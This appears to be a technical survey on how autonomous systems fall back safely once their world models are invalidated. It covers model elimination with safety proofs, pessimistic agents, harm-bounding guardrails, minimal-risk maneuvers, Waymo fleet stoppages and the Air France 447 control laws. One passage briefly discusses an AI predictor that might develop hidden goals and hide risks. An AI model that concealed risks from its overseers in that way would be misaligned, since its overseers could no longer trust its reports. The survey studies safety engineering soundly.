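Half a second later, the car measures a deceleration of 4.5 meters per second squared, with an error of at most 0.5. The true value is therefore between 4.0 and 5.0, which rules out ice. The worst-case stopping distance from 15 meters per second falls to 27.3 meters, leaving almost 33 meters to spare. The car could release the brakes and roll for about 2.5 seconds before it had to brake again.

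The car still can't distinguish a wet road from weak brakes, but it can stop without doing so. To swerve safely instead, it could steer only as sharply as a wet road allows, because the road may be wet.

The result depends on the limit assumed for measurement error. If the measurement could be off by as much as 3 meters per second squared, the data would not rule out ice, and the car would still have to plan for a stopping distance of 57.3 meters.

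### Proofs that change with the model

Each candidate model needs its own safety proof, and writing these proofs by hand is slow. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, generate the candidates and their proofs together. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using rewards. "Off-model" means that the designers do not have a single accurate model beforehand.

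A *verification-preserving model update* starts with a model, a controller and a proof script that a theorem prover can run. It changes the model and adjusts the script so that the script proves the new version safe. The simplest update replaces an unknown quantity, such as the maximum braking force, with a measured value everywhere in the model and proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and makes the controller keep a larger margin. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, so the controller has to stay clear of the whole circle.

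Updating models and proofs takes a lot of computation, so Fulton and Platzer recommend doing it before deployment. During operation, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Use ModelPlex monitors to discard models that don't fit the last change of state.
2. List the actions that are safe under every surviving model.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of them.
4. Carry out the action, observe the result and update the learned controller.

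The theorem guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, under two main conditions. The initial set must contain an accurate model, and every state must offer at least one action that is safe under all surviving models. The guarantee covers training as well as the finished controller.

A second version of the algorithm sometimes chooses an action because it will rule out a model. If every state has, for each wrong model, an action that exposes it and is safe under all the candidates, this version eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1. This condition is much stronger than the conditions for safety, and the theorem does not bound how long the elimination takes.

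Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to avoid the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the commanded acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations. It crashed 204 fewer times and earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that relies on a single model.

In a second test, a car crossed an intersection and then approached a crosswalk, where a pedestrian might stay on the sidewalk or step into the road. The algorithm restored the full list of candidate models at the start of each subtask, because evidence about the intersection did not show what the pedestrian would do. These tests confirm that the algorithm works as the theorem predicts when the list contains the right model, but they do not show how often designers will write such a list. The researchers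 translated the monitoring conditions into Python by hand, so the proofs did not cover the exact program that ran.

### From a list to a range

Brake strength can take any value, so a short list of candidates may miss the true one, and designers can use a range instead. Suppose the brakes on a dry road deliver a fraction b of the commanded deceleration, between 0.6 and 1. The car commands 5 meters per second squared and measures 4.0, with an error of at most 0.5, so b must be between 0.7 and 0.9. It then commands 6 and measures 5.2, with the same error bound, which puts b between 0.78 and 0.95. Only values from 0.78 to 0.9 fit both measurements. This reduces the worst-case stopping distance from 27.3 to 20.9 meters.

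*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends Fulton and Platzer's approach. Experts prove a controller safe for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities, and the system tightens the bounds as it collects data. The proof also requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

Sensor noise may have no hard limit, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers set a *safety budget*, which is the total chance of error they allow, such as one in 10 million per episode. Each statistical estimate uses up part of it. Once the budget is gone, the system stops making such estimates but keeps the bounds it has. The system must also decide which measurements to combine before it sees their values, because choosing favorable ones afterward would invalidate the stated error rate.

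Feng and colleagues tested this on simulated trains, a robot and an aircraft. None of the protected systems crashed. On unfamiliar tracks with unknown slopes, a train with adaptive bounds earned an average reward of about 9.1, compared with 5.8 for one with fixed bounds. A train with no protection earned slightly more, between 9.5 and 10.0, but crashed about 100 times during training. The guarantee holds only if the equations and the noise description match the environment, though the exact values may be unknown.

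### Robust adaptive predictive control

Control engineers combine the same kind of update with model predictive control. At each step, the controller computes a *tube*, a series of sets containing every state the system could reach under any surviving parameter value and any permitted disturbance. It chooses commands that keep the whole tube within the safety limits.

*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) gives the update as a formula. After each step, the parameter values θ that fit the latest measurement are

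Δₜ = {θ : xₜ − A(θ)xₜ₋₁ − B(θ)uₜ₋₁ is a permitted disturbance}

The matrices A(θ) and B(θ) describe how the previous state and command affect the next state. The values of θ that the data still allow are those in both Δₜ and the previous set. As the set of allowed values shrinks, the tube shrinks too, so the controller can operate closer to its limits.

The set of surviving values shrinks only if the measurements are informative. A system resting at its target provides little information about how it responds to commands. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) therefore rewards the controller for varying its commands. With enough variation, the set converges to the true value with probability 1. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead encourages exploration that should improve the controller's worst-case performance.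 Both methods keep the system within its safety limits while the controller learns.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to faults. The controller varies its commands more when the set of values the data still allow is large, and returns to normal control as the set shrinks. The simulated fault changed one coefficient from 1 to 0.99, while random disturbances of up to 0.01 acted on the system.

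Their method detected this fault in 99.2 percent of 120 runs. A controller that did no probing detected it in 84.2 percent, and an adaptive controller that always had to vary its commands by a minimum amount detected it in 44.2 percent. When they detected the fault, they took an average of 3.9, 5.9 and 6.3 steps, respectively. Probing was less useful for a severe fault, which the controller without probing detected slightly faster because the fault itself disturbed the system enough to be detected.

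Three papers from 2026 relax some of the usual assumptions. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* handles nonlinear systems by planning for the worst case over all models that fit the data. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* covers controllers that cannot measure the full state directly. *Adaptive Tube MPC* recalculates the feedback rule and the shape of the tube as the model improves. Recalculating them can leave the planning problem without a solution, so the algorithm includes a backup branch that returns to the previous step.

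### Models with probabilities

The methods so far treat every surviving model alike, however unlikely it is. When a world model is partly random, designers can plan for a range of probabilities instead. A *Markov decision process* describes a system by the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Its robust version, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published in 2005, assumes the worst probabilities within a stated tolerance:

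V(s) = max over actions a of min over permitted P of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

V(s) is the guaranteed value of state s, r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the robot whose steps to the right succeed with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, the planner would use 0.65 wherever slipping left is dangerous.

The designers still need to know how large the tolerance should be. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that learning the probabilities accurately everywhere would mean visiting the failure states the system is supposed to avoid. They propose a pessimistic agent that assigns probabilities to many world models and updates them with Bayes' rule. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level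 β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and picks the plan for which this is highest.

In the car example, suppose the probabilities are 90 percent for a wet road, 7 percent for weak brakes and 3 percent for ice. With β at 0.95, the first two models are enough, and the car plans for 27.3 meters. With β at 0.98, it has to include ice and plan for 57.3 meters.

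Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so the agent can defer to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when it believes the mentor might earn much more reward than it would, and it always defers if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often.

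The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. A model could match the real world until such an event occurs and predict no reward from then on. No earlier observation can rule this model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and avoids the event. The chance that the agent ever causes the event by its own action is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the model's initial probability. If w is 0.001, keeping this bound below 1 percent requires β to be above 0.99999.

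The result applies even to disasters that the designers cannot describe, but the set of models must contain the true one, and the general form of the agent needs far too much computation to build. The result also guarantees that the agent will ask the mentor for help less often, but sets no limit on how long this takes. If the agent still needs help often in the first minutes after an alarm, the mentor will be of little use to a car about to hit something.

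### Bounding harm with plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check for individual actions. Its guardrail rejects an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm. The guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

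If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times:

actual probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

In the car example, suppose the three candidates started out equally likely and δ is 5 percent. Then α must be below 0.0167, so ice, at 3 percent, is still plausible. If the obstacle is 40 meters away, the car cannot stop in time on ice, so the guardrail will treat a crash as certain. Averaging over the three candidates would give only a 3 percent risk.

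The bound becomes more conservative as the list of theories grows. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00005, so the guardrail would have to account for some very improbable theories.

An experiment tested this in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible rules for the rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the actions with the highest rewards tended to be the most dangerous. With α near 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The experiment therefore supports the bound but gives little reason to prefer it to averaging at those values.

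It also showed that checking one action at a time can let risk accumulate. When the guardrail allowed a 10 percent risk per action, explosions were common even if it knew the true rule. A 10 percent risk on each of 25 actions adds up to a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that an AI predictor used to estimate such risks is unlikely to develop hidden goals if its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. When the predictor estimates that an answer or action would raise the risk of harm too much, the system withholds its prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, plans to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

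This argument addresses a different danger than the 2024 bound does. It covers a predictor that hides risks, but not errors caused by too little data. Its guarantee is relative to the predictions justified by the predictor's data, which may not include the hazard. After an invalidation alarm, missing data is often the main problem.

### When no action is safe or no model is left

If the obstacle is only 40 meters away, no amount of braking is safe under all three candidates. On ice, the car would hit the obstacle at 8.2 meters per second (30 kilometers per hour) even with full braking. Fulton and Platzer's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that a safe action always exists. In the experiment by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. That is not possible for a moving car, so its designers need a second rule, such as choosing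 the action with the least severe worst outcome. Under that rule, the car would still brake fully.

Designers can prevent this situation by keeping the car far enough from obstacles before the alarm. If detection and response take 0.7 seconds, a car that must still allow for ice needs 67.8 meters of clear road. The car can therefore be less cautious only after the data rule out ice.

The observations may also rule out every candidate model. Daniels and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system has changed, since data from before and after a fault may not fit any single model. Their controller restarts from the original range of parameter values. If the new data do not fit that range either, they say the safety guarantees no longer apply and recommend shutting the system down immediately.

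Wrongly ruling out the true model is more dangerous when some wrong models remain than when none do. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) added a constant error of 0.05 to the measurements in a small estimation problem. The set of values still allowed by the data shrank until it excluded the true value, but it became empty only after 13 measurements. In between, a controller using the set would have relied on wrong values without warning.

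The same could happen to the car if the road is wet for the next 10 meters and icy after that. The first measurements fit the wet-road model and rule out the model in which the whole road is icy. If the car then starts braking 27.3 meters from the obstacle, it will reach the ice too fast and hit the obstacle at 7.7 meters per second (28 kilometers per hour). The list of models didn't include a road that becomes icy further ahead.

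The table compares four replies to these problems.

| Reply | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the noise limits | The sensors are less accurate than assumed | Wrong models survive longer, so the system stays cautious |
| Drop old data | The system or its surroundings have changed | Models that the old data had ruled out return |
| Add candidates | Engineers can describe the missing possibility | Each one needs a proof and may forbid more actions |
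| Stop | A safe stop is possible without the rejected models | The task ends, and stopping may itself be dangerous |

Automatically widening the noise limits is risky because wide enough limits can make almost any model fit. Engineers should set the limits from sensor tests before deployment. If the system changes over time, engineers can continuously drop old data. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019), for example, uses only a moving window of recent measurements. A short window adapts quickly but discards useful evidence, while a long one may mix data from before and after a change.

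Adding candidate models is mostly a job for engineers between missions, because each new model needs a new proof. During operation, the system can sensibly return first to the full original set of models, take only actions that are safe under every model in it, and stop if the data contradict that set too.

### When a test is too risky

A system can often rule out models faster by testing them, but each test must be safe under every model it is meant to distinguish. Fulton and Platzer allow only such tests, and Daniels and colleagues keep their probing commands inside the tube. Some tests carry almost no physical risk. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. It learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge.

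Testing for ice is harder. Braking gently at 1.5 meters per second squared can't distinguish ice from a wet road, because even ice provides that much grip. If measurements can be off by up to 0.5 meters per second squared, the car has to command about 3 to be sure of the difference. Ice can't provide that much grip, so the test may lock the wheels, and a car close behind may not stop in time. It is best to run the test on an empty road, long before the car has to rely on the result.

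A test can also use up the stopping distance it was meant to save. Suppose the car has ruled out ice and must determine whether its brakes are weak. Under full braking, it would slow at 4.9 meters per second squared on a wet road and 4.1 with weak brakes, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Commanding a deceleration of 3 would separate the two cases, because the car would slow at 3.0 on the wet road but only 1.8 with weak brakes. In either case, though, the car would slow less than under full braking and travel farther during the test.

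If the car spends half a second on this test at 15 meters per second and its brakes are weak, it will need 31.4 meters to stop instead of 27.3. With the obstacle 30 meters away, immediate full braking would have stopped the car in time under both models, but after the test it hits the obstacle at 3.4 meters per second (12 kilometers per hour).

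## Minimal-risk maneuvers in automated driving

In the examples so far, the car's fallback was to brake, and the calculation ended once the car stopped. On a public road, it also matters where the car stops, how long it stays there and how many other cars stop at the same time. Driverless taxis in San Francisco have had all three problems since December 2025.

### What the standards define

The engineering association SAE International classifies automated driving in its document J3016. The 2021 edition defines a *minimal-risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, notes that the definition did not include the words "stable, stopped" until that edition. A car stopped in its own lane or on the shoulder meets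 the definition.

*Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) defines a *minimal-risk maneuver* as the automated fallback by which the driving system reaches a minimal-risk condition. J3016 does not define the maneuver separately.

The level of automation determines who must perform the fallback. At Level 3 of J3016, the car drives itself under limited conditions, but a person must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition without a driver. If the driving system has failed completely, it cannot perform a minimal-risk maneuver, and a simpler vehicle function, called a failure mitigation strategy, brings the car to a halt.

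The "minimal" in "minimal-risk maneuver" does not mean the lowest possible risk. Karakaya notes that nobody can know the true minimum in advance, because it depends on what other road users do next.

### Three ways to stop

The ISO standard applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. According to the contents list published by ISO, its state diagram includes active automated driving, the minimal-risk condition, "sustained standstill management" and manual driving. After stopping, the car therefore has to remain stationary until a person drives it away or automated operation resumes. The standard has separate requirements for each of these steps.

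The ISO standard does not cover how to detect a failure or decide that a maneuver should begin. ISO explains that too many different cases can start a maneuver, and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. An invalidation alarm is one such case, so designers have to write their own rule for responding to it.

ISO distinguishes three types of maneuver. The requirements in the second column follow from the movements themselves.

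| Type | What the car must still be able to do | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brake and keep the wheels straight | On the road ahead, perhaps across a lane marking |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brake, steer and locate the edges of its lane | In its own lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | All of this, plus keep driving, watch nearby traffic and find a free shoulder | Outside the traffic lanes |

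The 2024 standard sets requirements and tests for the first two types only. ISO registered a project for the third in August 2024.

Stopping in a straight line needs the least sensing, but it works badly on a bend. A car that brakes at 4 meters per second squared from 15 meters per second needs 28 meters to stop. On a curve with a radius of 200 meters, it would stop about 2 meters from the center of its lane. A car 1.8 meters wide in a lane 3.5 meters wide has 0.85 meters to spare on each side, so it would stop partly in the next lane or off the road.

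The choice among the three maneuvers depends on what the car can still do. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) recommends parking outside the traffic lanes if steering, braking, propulsion and obstacle detection still work well enough, and otherwise making a controlled stop in the car's path. The car can also switch maneuvers partway, for example if it is heading for the shoulder and finds it blocked, and the ISO framework provides for this.

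The vehicle may not need to stop. Karakaya describes a 2019 white paper in which 11 companies proposed intermediate conditions for a highway system that normally drives at up to 130 kilometers per hour. The system could first ask the driver to take over, or it could slow to 80 kilometers per hour and continue. It would stop in its lane only as the last of the three conditions.

### Ten seconds of warning

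UN Regulation 157 gives numbers for one kind of automated driving. It covers lane-keeping systems, which are comparable to Level 3. The first version, from 2021, limited them to 60 kilometers per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. By Karakaya's account, the sequence is as follows:

- **At 0 seconds**, the system tells the driver to take over.
- **By 4 seconds**, the warning must become more urgent.
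- **After 10 seconds at the earliest**, the system begins the minimal-risk maneuver if the driver has not responded. It may brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared.
- **After about 14 seconds**, a car that was traveling at 60 kilometers per hour has stopped. From 130, this takes about 19 seconds.

In a minimal-risk maneuver, the car normally stops in its lane, but it may change lanes first if that is less risky. The maneuver can begin sooner after a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane-keeping system. If a collision is imminent, the system performs a separate emergency maneuver and brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared.

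Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over. A review of 129 studies that Karakaya cites found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But at 130 kilometers per hour, the car travels 361 meters in ten seconds, then another 163 while braking to a stop. On the slippery road from the earlier examples, where the tires can slow the car at only 2.94 meters per second squared, braking would take 222 meters.

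The ten-second wait suits a highway exit that the system knows about in advance much better than an alarm about the road surface, after which the car would spend those ten seconds relying on a model just found to be wrong. A wrong friction coefficient is not obviously a "severe failure" of the car or its software, so designers would have to show that it counts as one or have the car keep enough distance in normal driving to allow for the wait.

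Drivers can also interfere with the maneuver. Karakaya ran four studies of this phase and found that people often preferred a different maneuver from the one the car performed, and that this was the main reason they intervened. If the driver steers one way while the car steers the other, the result may be more dangerous than either maneuver alone. Regulation 157 lets the system block driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

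### The UN rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring after deployment and a data recorder (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the system is safe, than on fixed tests with pass marks (session reports collected under UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

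The forum adopted two texts under separate international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists one as UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent its formal notification on July 30. The regulation will apply in member countries that have not objected or opted out by the date it takes effect. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not become national law by itself. Each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator.

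An amendment in UNECE's *ADS* also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex of the draft global text, next to a deceleration threshold of 4 meters per second squared. The new term does not imply that the risk is as low as possible.

The rules specify when a car must reach a minimal-risk condition, but not how or where. Proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a car that has stopped completely and applied its parking brake. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

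A car can therefore comply with the definition and still stop in a bad place. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting duties, manufacturers do not have to report a successful fallback that ended in an unsafe location, and the regulation does not define what makes a location unsafe. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that cars must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group may revisit such points in its next amendments, and final drafts are due by January 2029.

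### Is it acceptable to stop in the lane?

One argument for allowing a car to stop in its lane is that sometimes it can't do anything else. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists a broken axle, a failed steering or braking component, several sensors that contradict one another, and a road that suddenly floods as examples. In stop-and-go traffic, a car running on backup power may lose power before it reaches the shoulder. The Consortium therefore wants every car to remain able to make a controlled stop at all times, even while it is attempting a better maneuver.

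Stopping in place also requires less information about the car's surroundings than pulling over does, and that information may be unreliable after an alarm. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was pulling over after a crash that its software had misclassified.

A stopped car is a hazard for the drivers behind it. A driver traveling at 130 kilometers per hour who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs 147 meters to stop. If the automated car stopped because the road is slippery, the driver behind is on the same slippery road and needs 276 meters at a friction coefficient of 0.3.

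The definitions in J3016 and the European Union's rules also cover only the risk of a crash. They leave out other harms a stopped car can cause, such as delaying an ambulance by blocking its way or leaving a passenger stuck inside for an hour.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for several years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for a minimal-risk condition. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to complete its fallback.

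The Consortium and Smith disagree less than they seem to, since the Consortium also prefers parking and nearly all its examples involve a damaged car or an impassable road. Smith's objection concerns a car that could keep driving but stops because its software cannot determine what to do. The standards treat both kinds of stop alike, although the car Smith describes has many more options, such as turning into a side street or continuing slowly to a parking space.

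In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a remote operator to ask a car that has already stopped to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 kilometers per hour. The car still drives itself and must be able to do so safely. This reduces the harm from a poor first choice of stopping place, as long as an operator is available.

### The San Francisco blackout

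On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker, who gives advice but does not steer, to confirm its choice before it goes. The blackout caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

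The figure of 7,000 is weak evidence of how well the fallback worked, because Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long. Even if the number of long waits had been only 1 percent of that figure, cars would have blocked 70 lanes or intersections.

Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff. Smith considered this and two other possibilities: the cars may have rejected every suggestion the staff could make, or Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but its account does not rule out that poor management of the queue made them worse.

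San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles, and asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the road. Fortune (2025) interviewed a passenger who tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, gave up because so many others were calling, and walked.

Waymo paused its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow trucks worked for hours before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked during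 smaller outages.

### When one event stops a whole fleet

A fallback can work for years and then fail within hours. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which needs remote help once every two hours, so together they send at most 500 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can handle 120 an hour and a team of eight can handle 960, nearly twice as many as the cars send.

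Now suppose a blackout makes every car request help after ten minutes of driving. The team still answers 960 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 62 minutes, driving for ten minutes and waiting for 52. At any moment, about 840 of the 1,000 cars are stopped.

Doubling the team to 16 would still leave about 680 cars waiting, and clearing the queue would take about 50 people. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars could drive for an hour between requests, the original eight people could nearly keep up, and the average wait would fall to a few minutes. Waymo's main change after the blackout aimed to reduce requests.

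The team of eight was large enough only while the cars needed help at different times. A citywide event is a common-cause failure that can make many cars need help at once, and tow crews and customer support can run short in the same way. Such an event can also cut off the help itself, since the blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

The stopped cars then make the problem worse by blocking other cars, as Smith noticed in pictures of robotaxis from the blackout. A car behind a stalled one may need help it would not have needed on a clear road, and answering its request doesn't help until the car in front moves. Smith therefore suggests that companies may have to manage the fleet as a whole and free particular cars first.

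Robotaxis can also stop for reasons other than a disaster in the city. At least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overloaded remote staff and cars blocking the road. After the blackout, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill would measure how long the last car in the queue has to wait, which a trial with a single car cannot do.

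### Does a stopped car stay safe?

On July 4, 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks displays filled the streets, and Waymo's cars got stuck along with everyone else. Some apparently ran out of battery power and stopped in the middle of the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to reach and move the cars.

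An electric car uses power even when it stands still. One with 6 kilowatt-hours left, drawing 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, will empty its battery in two hours. The Consortium recommended in 2019 that whatever holds a stopped car in place should not depend on the car's power. This keeps a car with an empty battery from rolling away, but the car still can't clear a lane or respond to remote advice. A robotaxi can't recharge in traffic, so its designers should treat standing still as a fallback with a time limit. The car would need to leave for a parking space or charger while it still had enough power to get there.

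On the morning of November 18, 2026, water covered two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of it and blocked one of the few usable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times when it met flooded streets, and the passenger could no longer reach customer support. Each stop may have been reasonable by itself, but together they left the passenger stranded.

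Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area robotaxi service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) notes that California had barred the company's cars from freeways the day before.

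Continuing to drive can be more dangerous than stopping. In late April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane and was swept into a creek. The following month, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A car that stops more readily is less likely to be swept away, but it will block more streets that are passable. It may also be unsafe where it stops, because the water can keep rising.

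Better estimates of water depth would reduce both errors. Turning around before the flooded stretch would too, but the car must recognize the problem while it still has a way out. A company can also keep its cars off the road. Before the next storm, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday, November 23 (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The forecast gave Waymo time to do that, but the December blackout came without warning, when the cars were already on the road.

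## Airbus flight-control laws and the Air France 447 accident

An airliner can't stop in flight, so if its autopilot loses a measurement it needs, it usually hands control to the pilots at once. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an Airbus A330, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, for about a minute. The computers switched to their fallback mode as designed. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

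### Three control laws

When a pilot moves the sidestick of an A330, computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus calls each set of rules for this calculation a *control law*. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, describes three main laws.

The *load factor* is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, so it is 1 in level flight. The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

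| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick to the side | Protections | What causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack | The default when nothing serious has failed |
| Alternate | Commands a load factor | Version 1 commands a rate of roll; version 2 moves the surfaces directly | The load-factor limit stays; a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack; the rest shrink or disappear | For version 2, airspeeds that disagree or drop suddenly |
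| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None, only a stall warning | Further failures, such as the loss of all three primary flight-control computers |

Lift grows with the angle of attack only up to a point. Beyond that point the wing stalls, and lift falls while drag keeps rising. The aircraft won't stall in normal law even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but it can stall in alternate law.

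In the Simplex architecture, the fallback mode has the stronger guarantee. Airbus's fallback laws instead remove protections, because those protections depend on measurements that the computers have just rejected. A limit on the angle of attack, for example, does more harm than good if the measured angle is wrong.

### Comparing three airspeeds

A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft calculates its airspeed by comparing this with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, each with its own electronics, and the flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If the readings are 276, 274 and 190 knots, they discard the 190 and use the average of the other two, 275. If those two later differ too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law 2.

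This works when probes fail one at a time. But three probes in the same cloud can ice over together, a common-cause failure, and their wrong speeds may then agree. To cover this case, the law also changes to alternate 2 if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

Separate computers run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director. The autothrust sets engine power, and the flight director uses a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display to show where to steer. All three functions need at least two valid sources of air data, so the autopilot can disconnect without notice when the measured airspeeds disagree. The Air France 447 pilots had no time to prepare to take over, whereas a driver under UN Regulation 157 normally has ten seconds.

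At high altitude, ice crystals bounce off the outside of a heated probe but can enter the tube faster than the heater melts them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. Flight 447's probes met requirements stricter than the certification rules, but the BEA says no wind tunnel can reproduce every condition a crew may encounter.

### From 35,000 feet to the sea

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC. The two copilots were flying through the edge of a cloud layer near the equator when the probes iced over.

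| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Airspeed on the left display | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | Falls from about 275 to 60 knots | The autopilot disconnects and alternate law begins |
| 02:10:36 | About 37,000 ft | Valid again at 223 knots | The aircraft is still climbing |
| 02:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | Valid | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 02:11:06 | Close to its peak of 38,000 ft | About 185 knots | All three displayed speeds agree again |
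| About 02:11:42 | About 35,000 ft | Becomes invalid | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | Sea level | – | Impact, with the nose 16 degrees up |

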